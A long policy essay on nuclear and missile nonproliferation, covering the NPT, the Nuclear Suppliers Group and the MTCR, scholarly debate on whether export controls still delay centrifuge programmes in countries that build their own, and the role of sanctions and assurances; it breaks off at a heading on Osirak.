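# Nuclear and Missile Nonproliferation After Countries Learned to Build Their Own

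## What the three regimes control, and what domestic production changes

Nuclear and missile nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons and the rockets that can carry them from spreading to more countries. Much of it rests on three arrangements. The first is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, in which nearly all states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. The other two, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG, 1975) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR, 1987), are informal groups of exporting countries that agree on what to sell and on what conditions. Both groups practise supplier denial, which means refusing to sell a technology so that the buyer cannot build a weapon with it.

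Refusing to sell controlled equipment works against a country that has to import it. India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea each came to make much of that equipment at home, and officials and scholars disagree about what restrains a country once it can do that.

### The Nonproliferation Treaty

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested a nuclear device since then.

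The main duties are in the first four articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes in full. In Article I, the weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the other members agree not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.

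Article III adds verification by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These apply to all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whether imported or produced at home, so specialists call them full-scope safeguards. The article's second paragraph bars all parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material involved is under safeguards.

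Article IV, the other half of the bargain, recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how.

The combination of Articles II and IV matters to a country that makes its own equipment because the treaty does not list any technology that a member may not own. Enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, to a few percent for reactor fuel or about 90% for weapons, and much the same machines can do both. Governments have argued for decades over how far Article IV protects enrichment plants. By the text alone, a member that builds one for peaceful purposes, declares it and admits inspectors has broken no rule.

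Article X of the NPT also lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The NPT's drafters tightened that treaty's exit terms by adding the notice to the Security Council and the written statement. The departing state still judges for itself whether events justify withdrawal, and the article provides for no vote or penalty. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* counts 191 parties as of August 2016 and one announced withdrawal, North Korea's in 2003.

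### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The treaty's export rule did not define equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to write a definition. They produced a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards. The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members, but it only interprets the NPT. This limited its reach in the 1970s, when France, a major exporter, was outside the treaty.

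On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada and the United States asserted that it contained material India had diverted from their peaceful nuclear trade (Hibbs 2017, *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The United States then gathered the main nuclear exporters, regardless of their NPT status. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975, and an enlarged group of fifteen published its guidelines in 1978.

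Those guidelines left a large gap. A buyer had to accept safeguards on what it imported, but it could keep inspectors out of whatever it had built itself. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) shows from British archives that France refused. By the British government's count, four of the seven founders supported the condition and two more would have agreed if France had. The members also put off deciding how to handle dual-use goods, which are industrial products with a nuclear application. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

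Hibbs describes this as an era when Washington and Moscow cooperated successfully and kept their rivalry out of the group. Both accounts can be true, because much of the cooperation Hibbs has in mind, such as sharing intelligence on South Africa's weapons programme, took place outside the group, which was not meeting. Stewart's files show British officials approaching other governments one by one because they had no forum to use.

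The suppliers came back together after the 1991 Gulf War, when they learned how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced with dual-use imports. At Warsaw in 1992, the year France joined the NPT, the group adopted the two rules that still define it. One made full-scope safeguards a condition for significant new nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. The other created a second control list, for dual-use goods. Because the group uses the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its 1974 nuclear explosion, and the safeguards condition applied to it until the members exempted it in 2008.

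The two lists work differently:

- Part 1, the trigger list, covers nuclear material, reactors, and plants and equipment for enrichment or for reprocessing, which is the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. It also covers the related technology, such as design information, which the NPT's own export rule leaves out, as Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, pointed out on the group's behalf. The buyer needs full-scope safeguards.
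- Part 2 covers dual-use goods. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives machine tools and lasers as examples. Here the buyer needs safeguards only on the particular nuclear activity or facility for which it wants the item.

Since 2004 a "catch-all" rule has also let members stop an unlisted item when they suspect that it is going to a weapons programme.

The group now has 48 participating governments and decides by consensus. One member can therefore keep out an applicant, as China has done with India, or hold up an addition to the lists. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that Russia has been vetoing new list entries in the NSG and in other export control groups. Members still agreed in 2025 to widen an existing entry, on a type of gas-cooling turbine, according to Nuclear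 Suppliers Group (2026) slides.

Individual sales do not require consensus. Each government decides on export licences under its own law, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply, according to the group's own account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier, but a government can still go ahead with a sale if it wants to. In January 2001 Russia shipped reactor fuel to India although 32 of the 34 members had declared that the sale would contradict Russia's commitments. China later sold reactors to Pakistan under an old bilateral agreement whose relevance the United States disputed.

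### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The seven largest Western economies, the G7, negotiated the MTCR in secret and announced it on 16 April 1987. It has since grown to 35 members, listed in its *Message on the Occasion of the 35th Anniversary*. India joined in 2016, but Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and China are not members.

The regime consists of guidelines and a technical annex with two categories. MTCR's *Missile Technology Control Regime* lists in Category I complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. Category I also includes their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets, and the factories that make them. Category II contains other rockets and unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and a long list of materials, components and equipment, most of which have uses outside missiles.

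MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* prescribe a "strong presumption to deny" Category I transfers, whatever their stated purpose, and ban any transfer of Category I production facilities. Members judge Category II sales case by case and with more latitude. By banning factory sales, the regime's founders tried to keep buyers from producing missiles domestically as well as from importing them.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the regime's 500-kilogram payload threshold was the presumed minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead, and its 300-kilometre range threshold was the presumed minimum distance for a strategic strike. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) traces the range to the performance of the Soviet Scud missile. In 1992 the members agreed to cover delivery systems for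 chemical and biological weapons too. Because those payloads can be much lighter, exporters had to judge what a buyer intended as well as what a missile could carry.

The guidelines state that they are not intended to impede national space programmes, but Category I covers both satellite launchers and ballistic missiles, which use virtually identical technology.

The MTCR is not based on a treaty. According to MTCR (2017), members set common rules by consensus and each government licenses its own exports, as in the NSG. No member can veto another's sale, and the regime has neither inspectors nor penalties. The United States has shown how loosely the rules constrain a powerful member. In 2020, after failing to win consensus for a change, it unilaterally stopped applying the strictest treatment to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour. It has since gone further. Arms Control Association's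 *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports a U.S. policy of reviewing drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft.

Nor do the guidelines limit what any country, member or not, builds for its own forces.

### Export controls, sanctions and treaty obligations

Public debate often runs three tools together, and they fail in different ways.

An export control is a rule by which a supplier government bars its own companies from exporting an item without a licence. Bromley and Maletta stress that such controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve a general security purpose, whereas a sanction targets one state, company or person to change its behaviour. They add that recent American and Chinese practice has made this distinction less clear. A treaty obligation, unlike either, is a promise made by the country it restrains.

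Of the three regimes, only export controls depend on the target needing to import the controlled item. If a country can make its own centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, a foreign refusal to sell it any changes little. Treaty obligations cover home-made and imported centrifuges alike, but they bind only members. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced that it was leaving. Sanctions can hurt even a country that builds every part of its weapons at home, provided it still depends on the outside world for something else, such as oil, bank credit or export earnings.

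In practice, measures mix these types. UN Security Council resolutions forbid supplying North Korea with anything on the NSG's lists, which is an export control used as a sanction. US law punishes those who sell MTCR-listed goods to certain countries, typically by barring them for two years from US government contracts, aid and arms sales. These sanctions on sellers support the MTCR, an export control that has no penalties of its own.

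Under the NSG's 1992 condition, a country that wants to buy one foreign reactor has to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those it built without help. The export control thus covers domestic production indirectly, through the buyer's promise to accept inspections. This works only while the country wants the import more than it wants to keep its own plants closed to inspectors.

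### Degrees of domestic production

In this field, domestic production means that a country can make the controlled item at home, even if it still imports some materials, parts or tools. Export controls may therefore still matter to a country that can produce the item. The better test is whether a control is binding, meaning that removing it would noticeably speed up, enlarge or improve the country's programme.

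Import dependence can be divided into four levels. At the highest, a country buys whole plants, such as a reactor or a complete reprocessing factory. There are few sellers, the contract is hard to hide, and a refusal can stop the project. In the 1970s France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, then cancelled under American pressure.

At the next level down, a country buys parts and assembles the plant itself. Pakistan had taken this route to enrichment before France told it of the cancellation in March 1977. Its centrifuge programme was under way by 1975, and its agents bought components in Europe, many of which were not on any control list. One was the inverter, which regulates the electricity supply to a motor. Ordinary inverters are used to run lifts, but a high-frequency type can drive centrifuges. British officials knew of the purchases as early as 1976 but decided to impose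 a control only in 1978.

The officials' files show why it is harder to deny a country parts than whole plants. Stewart reports that the officials sorted possible suppliers into groups. They believed that five countries already made suitable inverters and that another six were capable of it. They did not approach a third group of countries that could make inverters if they wished, which included Pakistan itself.

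At a still lower level, the country buys only materials and machine tools and makes the parts at home, as Iraq did. The NSG created its second control list in response. Its account does not name Iraq, but describes an NPT member that acquired uncontrolled dual-use goods and "then use[d] these items to build Trigger List items". These goods are ordinary industrial products with many honest buyers. A British official at the time said that treating every export as suspect would punish British industry, while accepting every plausible story would let some of the goods through.

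On the bottom rung the country buys nothing that matters. Export controls have stopped binding altogether, and only something else can restrain it.

A country is seldom on the same rung for every component and material. It may make its own centrifuge rotors but import the special steel for them, or build engines but buy guidance electronics. Domestic versions may also take longer to obtain, perform worse or be more expensive than the foreign original, in which case a control still constrains the country even though it can proceed without the import. A country's position on the ladder measures only its capability, not whether its government wants a weapon.

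The table classifies the four countries by their nuclear equipment. The dates are approximate because each programme used home-made and imported items side by side for years.

| Country | Approximate place on the ladder | NPT status | First nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Whole reactors in the 1950s and 1960s; reactors of its own by the 1980s, with some imports | Never joined | 1974 |
| Pakistan | Sought whole plants until the late 1970s; parts from the mid-1970s; working centrifuges by 1978, with imported inputs | Never joined | 1998 |
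| Iran | Centrifuge parts from the late 1980s; centrifuges of its own by the late 2000s, with imported materials | Joined in 1970 | None |
| North Korea | A Soviet research reactor in the 1960s; a reactor of its own by the mid-1980s; a centrifuge plant by about 2010, with imported materials | Joined in 1985; announced withdrawal in 2003 | 2006 |

None of the four clearly belongs on the bottom rung. Missiles would need a separate table, but the pattern is similar. According to the Arms Control Association, by 2021 all four had deployed missiles with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, and all had received some foreign help in building them.

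## Two views of what export controls still do: they delay, or they no longer matter

After learning to make centrifuges, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea still needed some foreign materials and tools, which suppliers could refuse to sell. Some specialists hold that such refusals slow a programme, raise its cost and limit its size and quality. Others hold that centrifuges have become so easy to make that a determined government will get them anyway, and that outsiders can only try to change its reasons for wanting a bomb.

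The two sides argue mostly about the gas centrifuge. Producing the nuclear explosive is the hardest step in building a weapon, and the centrifuge is the production method that spread. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) recounts its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast rotor. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a "cascade" that passes slightly richer gas from each stage to the next.

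### The case that controls still cause delay

David Albright, a physicist who has spent decades tracing covert nuclear purchases, notes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all relied on foreign procurement for their centrifuges. A Carnegie (2010) discussion with Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig started from the similar observation that governments pursuing the bomb rarely build their programmes alone and usually get help from other states, companies or smugglers.

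If a programme depends on orders from abroad, others can refuse, seize or trace them. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions revealed their purpose, according to Alexander Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, but it was probably making its own centrifuge parts by 2009. Albright's institute still works on this problem. In *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards from Studying Supply Chains*, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) examined covert purchases for the drones used against Ukraine and concluded that governments need to watch who can make and supply dual-use goods, including goods on no control list.

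*Frustration and Delay*, a 2019 article by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch on the secondary effects of supply-side controls, argues that they delay weapons programmes. Koch's later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, helps to explain why delay could matter. In Koch's account, leaders decide repeatedly whether to accelerate or reverse a weapons programme, rather than deciding once and then building the bomb as fast as possible. They rely on information that their scientists and generals slant to suit their own organisations. International constraints tightened after 1964 and again after 1974, and leaders have to weigh them at every decision.

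On this account, a control can change a programme's course even if it fails to stop it. Leaders reconsider a late and expensive project more often, and by then they may have a different enemy or a smaller budget, or have been replaced. This is hard to prove because historians can seldom document what a leader believed or which advice never arrived, especially in a closed state like the Soviet Union.

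Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), asks which countries get the technology in the first place. She argues that this depends on how hard the sellers compete. A seller that fears losing a customer will offer a lower price, a more sensitive product or looser conditions on its use, and buyers can play sellers off against each other. Their options for doing so grow quickly with the number of sellers. A buyer that can approach ten sellers, and pits four against each other at a time, has 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210 possible combinations. Even a buyer that talks to only one seller benefits, because the seller knows it has competitors.

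In Gheorghe's theory, only the great powers can suppress this competition among suppliers. They press suppliers to act as a cartel that withholds enrichment and reprocessing plants and attaches safeguards to what it sells. This works best when one power dominates the world and worst when there are several great powers. When there is more than one, it works better if their rivalry is less intense.

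The number of new nuclear-armed states fits the theory. Seven countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974 (roughly one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (one every eight years) and one between 1991 and 2014 (one in 24 years). Gheorghe counts a country from its first assembled bomb, even if untested, which puts Pakistan in the middle period.

But ten cases are few, and the same sequence would appear if fewer governments had wanted a bomb over time. Gheorghe does not test that explanation, since she assumes that security is the main motive and does not examine why countries want the weapon. Her count of which programmes used the nuclear market is more informative. Nuclear trade contributed to some degree to eight of the ten, all but the American and British ones.

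Gheorghe accepts that a country can also develop the technology itself, which protects it from outside interference but costs more and may be less efficient than other options. If a country can do this, a supplier cartel can affect how much the work costs and how long it takes, but cannot prevent it.

She also predicts that as power disperses among several states, the cartel will weaken and the weapon will spread further. There are early signs that the cartel is weakening. A Quincy Institute brief describes cooperation among the United States, Russia and China against proliferation as faltering, and Russia's vetoes in the NSG also suggest this. Newer sellers are another problem. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that the usual tools may slow such trade or make it more expensive but leave it largely unaffected.

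### The case that centrifuges have become too easy to deny

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the US State Department, doubts that suppliers have much left to withhold. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states can now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s. The technology required for a weapon has barely changed since then, while countries' skills, machine tools and access to information have steadily improved. A bomb programme can use the old design because it does not need the efficiency that a commercial fuel company would want.

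*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, that it would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and that in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

The historical evidence comes from 21 centrifuge programmes, according to Kemp in MIT News' *3 Questions*, though the article's abstract refers to twenty countries. Kemp's team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and studied what an engineer must be able to do to build a centrifuge. He concluded that lack of access to technology once held countries back but stopped doing so during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges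 with minimal staff and technical resources. Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could arguably match those resources today.

Much depends on what counts as an independent programme. The abstract sets a demanding standard, under which a country must be able to make the basic machine without foreign assistance and without any material that exporters could control. How to treat published knowledge is less clear. The Dutch and West German programmes were unclassified around 1960, so an engineer elsewhere could learn from them without receiving any help in the ordinary sense. Interviews are also limited as evidence, since the director of a national programme has reason to play down what came from abroad.

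Kemp also relies on secret American and British government studies. The American ones include reports for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the US nuclear agency, released in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). In February 1960 Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It would fit in a modest-sized building and need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older gaseous diffusion process.

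Union Carbide divided countries into three classes and estimated how long each would take to produce highly enriched uranium. It revised the estimates in 1964.

| Class of country | Examples in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without US know-how | 1964, with US know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | About 6.5 years | About 9 years, with some imported equipment | About 7 years, with some imported equipment |
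| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | About 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

These estimates give some support to both sides. Officials half a century ago already expected countries with limited industry to build a centrifuge plant in under a decade. But in the 1964 revision they also estimated that keeping American know-how secret would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two, and that a non-industrial country could not succeed alone. Kemp's conclusion follows from these estimates only if countries in the bottom class have since moved into the higher ones.

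The AEC also had a practical demonstration. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviet Union had held prisoner, had helped Soviet engineers develop a short, simple and reliable centrifuge. The AEC brought Zippe to the University of Virginia in 1958 to reproduce it, then paid Union Carbide to develop the design further. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people had learned to make every component in-house and run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency. When Union Carbide wrote its 1960 report, it knew of nobody who had successfully connected even two centrifuges.

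The experiment shows how little labour the job took. It is weaker evidence of a poor country's chances, because the team started from a proven design and could draw on American industry.

If Kemp is right about the technology, governments have to change what other countries want. For countries that seek the bomb out of fear, he proposes reducing the threats they face. He finds the desire for status harder to deal with, and suggests strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons until a leader who pursues them earns contempt at home and abroad. LobeLog's commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes Kemp's article as a call to shift the emphasis of policy towards motives without giving up controls altogether.

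### Where management comes in

A government can have the drawings, the steel and the money and still fail to build a working plant. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans traces the success or failure of weapons programmes to how political leaders manage their scientists. Engineers developing a centrifuge have to test, break and redesign it many times. A ruler who demands quick results, keeps changing the plan or rewards loyalty over competence makes that work much harder.

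Montgomery, who draws on Hymans and others, notes that nonmilitary regimes built around one ruler seem to pursue the bomb more often than other governments but succeed less often. Kemp agrees that management is the remaining difficulty. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their political and bureaucratic institutions, and expects the same in a small subset of future cases. He adds that technology barriers can make these weaknesses worse.

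That concession narrows the gap between the two camps. Export controls may barely hinder a competent programme, which can find a substitute for a missing part, but greatly hinder a badly run one, which cannot. Their value then depends on how well the governments likely to want a bomb next would run their programmes.

The main evidence that export controls delay weapons programmes is that these programmes cost more and take longer than they did during the Cold War. Josserand's dissertation *Efficiency Versus Effectiveness* (2025) examines why. Tighter controls would have that effect, but so would the shift from the great scientific powers that sought weapons in the 1940s and 1950s to weaker states with less experience managing large research projects.

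The two are hard to separate in Pakistan's case. Pakistan started from stolen European drawings that were incomplete and inaccurate. They described a complicated machine that the European enrichment company Urenco had already abandoned. They also lacked what Montgomery calls tacit knowledge, the practical understanding of why the designers had chosen a certain metal or tolerance. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two on average.

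Kemp can cite those figures as proof that foreign technology is unnecessary and sometimes a hindrance. Albright's side can answer that Pakistan chose the harder machine and could not make all the parts, so controls could restrict the ones it had to import. Both claims fit the four lost years. How long Pakistan would have taken with the simple design, or with the complicated one and open access to suppliers, cannot be determined from the figures.

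### Objections and replies

Not every country that could have built centrifuges alone did so to make a bomb. Kemp's list includes Italy and Sweden, which developed the technology but never built a weapon. The governments best known for seeking bombs with centrifuges mostly got help from abroad. North Korea may have come closest to self-sufficiency, but it worked from a Pakistani design.

Kemp's defenders can reply that these governments did not need the shortcut they chose. Montgomery partly agrees, arguing that such countries lacked confidence in their own industry and were drawn by the promise of a quick bomb. But the reply fails if Iran and Libya were right to doubt their industries, because then they could not realistically have built the simple centrifuge themselves at the time. A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network supplied both countries, said that they lacked the infrastructure,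 trained people and know-how.

It is also unclear how much capability matters once motives are taken into account. Kemp observes that most countries able to build the bomb have not done so, and Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, describes the same trend over five decades. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, attributes this restraint mainly to a political climate, created largely by the United States, that discourages governments from going further. But Mattiacci and Jones, who statistically modelled how countries enter and leave weapons programmes, found that having the technical means to build a bomb, known as latency, makes a country more likely to pursue and acquire one.

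These findings are compatible. Most countries able to build a bomb do not, but a country with the means is still more likely to build one than a country without them. Denying countries the means can therefore reduce the risk even where motives decide the outcome. The statistical link between having the means and building a bomb does not prove this by itself, because a government that already leans towards the bomb has more reason to acquire the means.

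A more basic objection to the delay argument is that slowing a programme by five years only postpones the bomb by five years, unless governments use that time to stop it. Sokolski, in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, complains that Washington has often had enough warning but failed to act, as when it held back from acting on intelligence about Khan and responded very late to North Korea's enrichment programme. The National Security Archive calls the Western effort to stop or slow Pakistan half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first.

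Supporters of controls might say that Pakistan is therefore a poor test of what controls can achieve. That defence is only partly convincing, because governments nearly always have competing priorities, and a policy that needs their undivided attention for a decade will often fail.

Montgomery gives the best examples of governments using time and warning. The Khan network's customers all used the same centrifuge parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. That knowledge helped the United States and Britain intercept a shipment to Libya in 2003, helped saboteurs damage Iran's enrichment work, and made bargains possible while the programmes were still small. Montgomery even calls the net effect of the centrifuge's spread a success for nonproliferation. North Korea does not fit that conclusion well. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so centrifuges did not hasten that test,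 but they have no doubt enlarged the country's stockpile since.

These successes came from watching purchases, which stop if a control pushes a country to make the item itself. The Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?* summarises Daniel Salisbury's finding that controls can encourage a country to start domestic production, smuggle more skilfully and build closer ties with less scrupulous suppliers. If so, controls may delay a programme by a few years but leave suppliers unable to track it. Kemp considers a secret centrifuge plant enormously difficult to detect. Montgomery is less pessimistic because a building full of centrifuges gives off heat, which probably helped analysts find a hidden North Korean site.

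Montgomery also raises the possibility that selling equipment can sometimes restrain a buyer better than refusing to sell it. A country that imports its equipment stays dependent on the seller, has less reason to develop its own, and lets outsiders see what it has. The risk is that the buyer learns from the imports or keeps the equipment after relations break down.

All these arguments draw on the programmes that historians know about, which are not a representative sample. A programme that produced centrifuges leaves machines, buildings and retired directors to interview. One that its government dropped after two years may leave only a few memos, and a country that never started because it expected suppliers to refuse its orders leaves no record. Studies of known programmes will therefore tend to understate how much export controls prevented.

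Albright's evidence is open to the opposite bias. Foreign purchases produce invoices, customs records and court cases, while parts made in a domestic workshop do not. An investigator who works from procurement records will see heavy dependence on imports partly because those records leave out domestic production. Many countries never started a nuclear weapons programme because they did not want a bomb, so the absence of a programme is not necessarily evidence that controls work.

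### Evidence that would separate the two views

A slow program that relied on parts bought abroad is consistent with both views. Cases where a country's access to technology changed while its government's motives stayed the same would be more useful evidence. If suppliers lift a control on an item the country already makes, its output of that item over the next few years shows whether the control was limiting production. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India comes close to such a test, though it concerned reactors and fuel more than centrifuges.

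If export controls still delay programmes, a sudden tightening, such as a large seizure or a new embargo, should lead to idle workshops, smaller plants or worse machines for years. If Kemp is right, it should cause a short pause while a home-made part replaces the imported one. Any test of the two views has to compare programmes of similar competence, or the effects of bad management will look like effects of the embargo.

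Archives of abandoned programmes would help correct the bias towards successes. Export controls deserve much of the credit if engineers reported that they could not get a particular steel or electronic part and the leader closed the project for that reason, but not if the parts were still arriving when the leader lost interest.

A delay was worth having if a new government, an agreement or an attack changed the outcome during the years gained, and if a faster programme would have reached the bomb before that happened.

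## Two views of what can replace export controls: penalties or a bargain

Export controls can delay a weapons programme, but one that outlasts them ends only if its government gives it up or someone destroys it. Some scholars think a government will hold back if it expects the harm from sanctions or an air strike to outweigh the value of the bomb. Others think a country able to enrich uranium can use that ability to bargain, and that its allies and rivals can offer it benefits in return for accepting a limit. Both methods could work on a country that makes its own centrifuges, because neither depends on it importing anything for its nuclear programme.

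### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Sanctions appear to have a poor record against nuclear weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a programme already under way, and found three successes. The failures include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and on Pakistan in 1977 and 1978.

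Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this count leaves out the countries that sanctions affected most. A government that expects heavy sanctions may never start a programme, in which case Washington never has to impose them. The governments that start anyway have little to lose or want the bomb badly enough to endure sanctions, so they are the least likely to give in later. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, debate the 2018 book in which Miller extended this argument. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares it to traffic law, where counting only speeding tickets misses the drivers who slowed down to avoid one.

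Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters a country only if the threat is credible and the country depends heavily on the United States. Before the mid-1970s, Washington did not consistently impose sanctions over nuclear weapons. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, Congress passed laws requiring penalties for countries that took certain steps towards a bomb, and Miller treats the threat as credible from 1976. He measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops.

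Brown University's Nicholas Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, because simply counting every country without a bomb as a success would have made it untestable. He examined whether countries more dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and whether this changed after 1976. He found that they were less likely to do so after that year. He also compiled his own list of American sanctions episodes and studied several countries through archives. The raw numbers also fit the argument, since by Miller's account nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. He adds that none of the later starters was firmly aligned with the United States.

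The NPT also came into force in the 1970s and the NSG began meeting, which, as the reviewer Julia Macdonald notes, makes the effect of American sanctions hard to isolate. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the sanctions laws did not. When he adds treaty membership to his statistical model, membership and dependence each reduce the odds of pursuit. He also points out that the Soviet Union and the big European exporters belonged to the NSG too, so its export controls should have held back countries whatever their alignment. Yet new programmes stopped appearing only among countries friendly to the United States.

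That reply does not rule out another explanation. A country that hosts American troops would suffer if they left, but it also has less need of a bomb while they stay. Dependent countries may therefore hold back because they fear losing American protection or because they are content with it, and only the first reason involves sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan are Miller's best evidence on this point, since both felt threatened enough to start nuclear programmes and then stopped under American pressure.

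Miller, in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds that sanctions can halt a programme that is already running if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. That was true of South Korea and Taiwan, which had begun before Congress acted and so had not expected them. A government can also underestimate how severe the sanctions will be, for instance if it prepares for American measures and then faces a much wider coalition. Fuhrmann thinks this helps to explain why Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down.

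For a country with few ties to the United States, only that second kind of surprise is likely to matter. Miller's theory therefore gives little reason to expect that Washington alone could stop a hostile government that makes its own centrifuges. Washington has also weakened its threat by enforcing it unevenly. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help and put the nuclear issue aside. Miller accepts that enforcement has varied but maintains that American policy was much stricter after China's first nuclear test in 1964 than before it.

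### Why a threat also needs a promise

Penalties deter a government only to the extent that it expects to fare better by stopping than by continuing. Suppose it puts the chance of sanctions at 90 percent if it continues and 70 percent if it stops. Only the 20-point difference gives it a reason to stop.

Miller himself came to see this as the weak point of American policy. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, he argues that governments have learned to expect punishment whether or not they comply. Iraq dismantled its programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States overthrew its government in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the NATO air campaign that brought down Muammar Qaddafi. The United States also left the 2015 nuclear deal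 with Iran while Iran was complying. Miller recommends that presidents consult Congress earlier, so that a deal has support from both parties. He also recommends that the United States settle the nuclear issue before its other disputes with a country, even if this means lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this problem the "assurance dilemma". The steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe that the threat will go away. The sanctions laws of the 1970s, for example, made penalties hard for a president to waive, which also made them hard to lift. By the counts Pauly cites, American threats of all kinds have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, and he thinks missing assurances are a large part of the reason.

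Pauly traces the target's fear to three sources. The same sanctions may serve several demands, so meeting one brings no relief. Another country may punish the target even if the country making the demands is satisfied. And a government that admits to a secret programme gives its opponents new evidence against it. The corresponding remedies are to attach separate penalties to separate demands, restrain allies who might spoil a settlement, and tell the target what is already known, so that confessing reveals little.

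### The argument over Osirak

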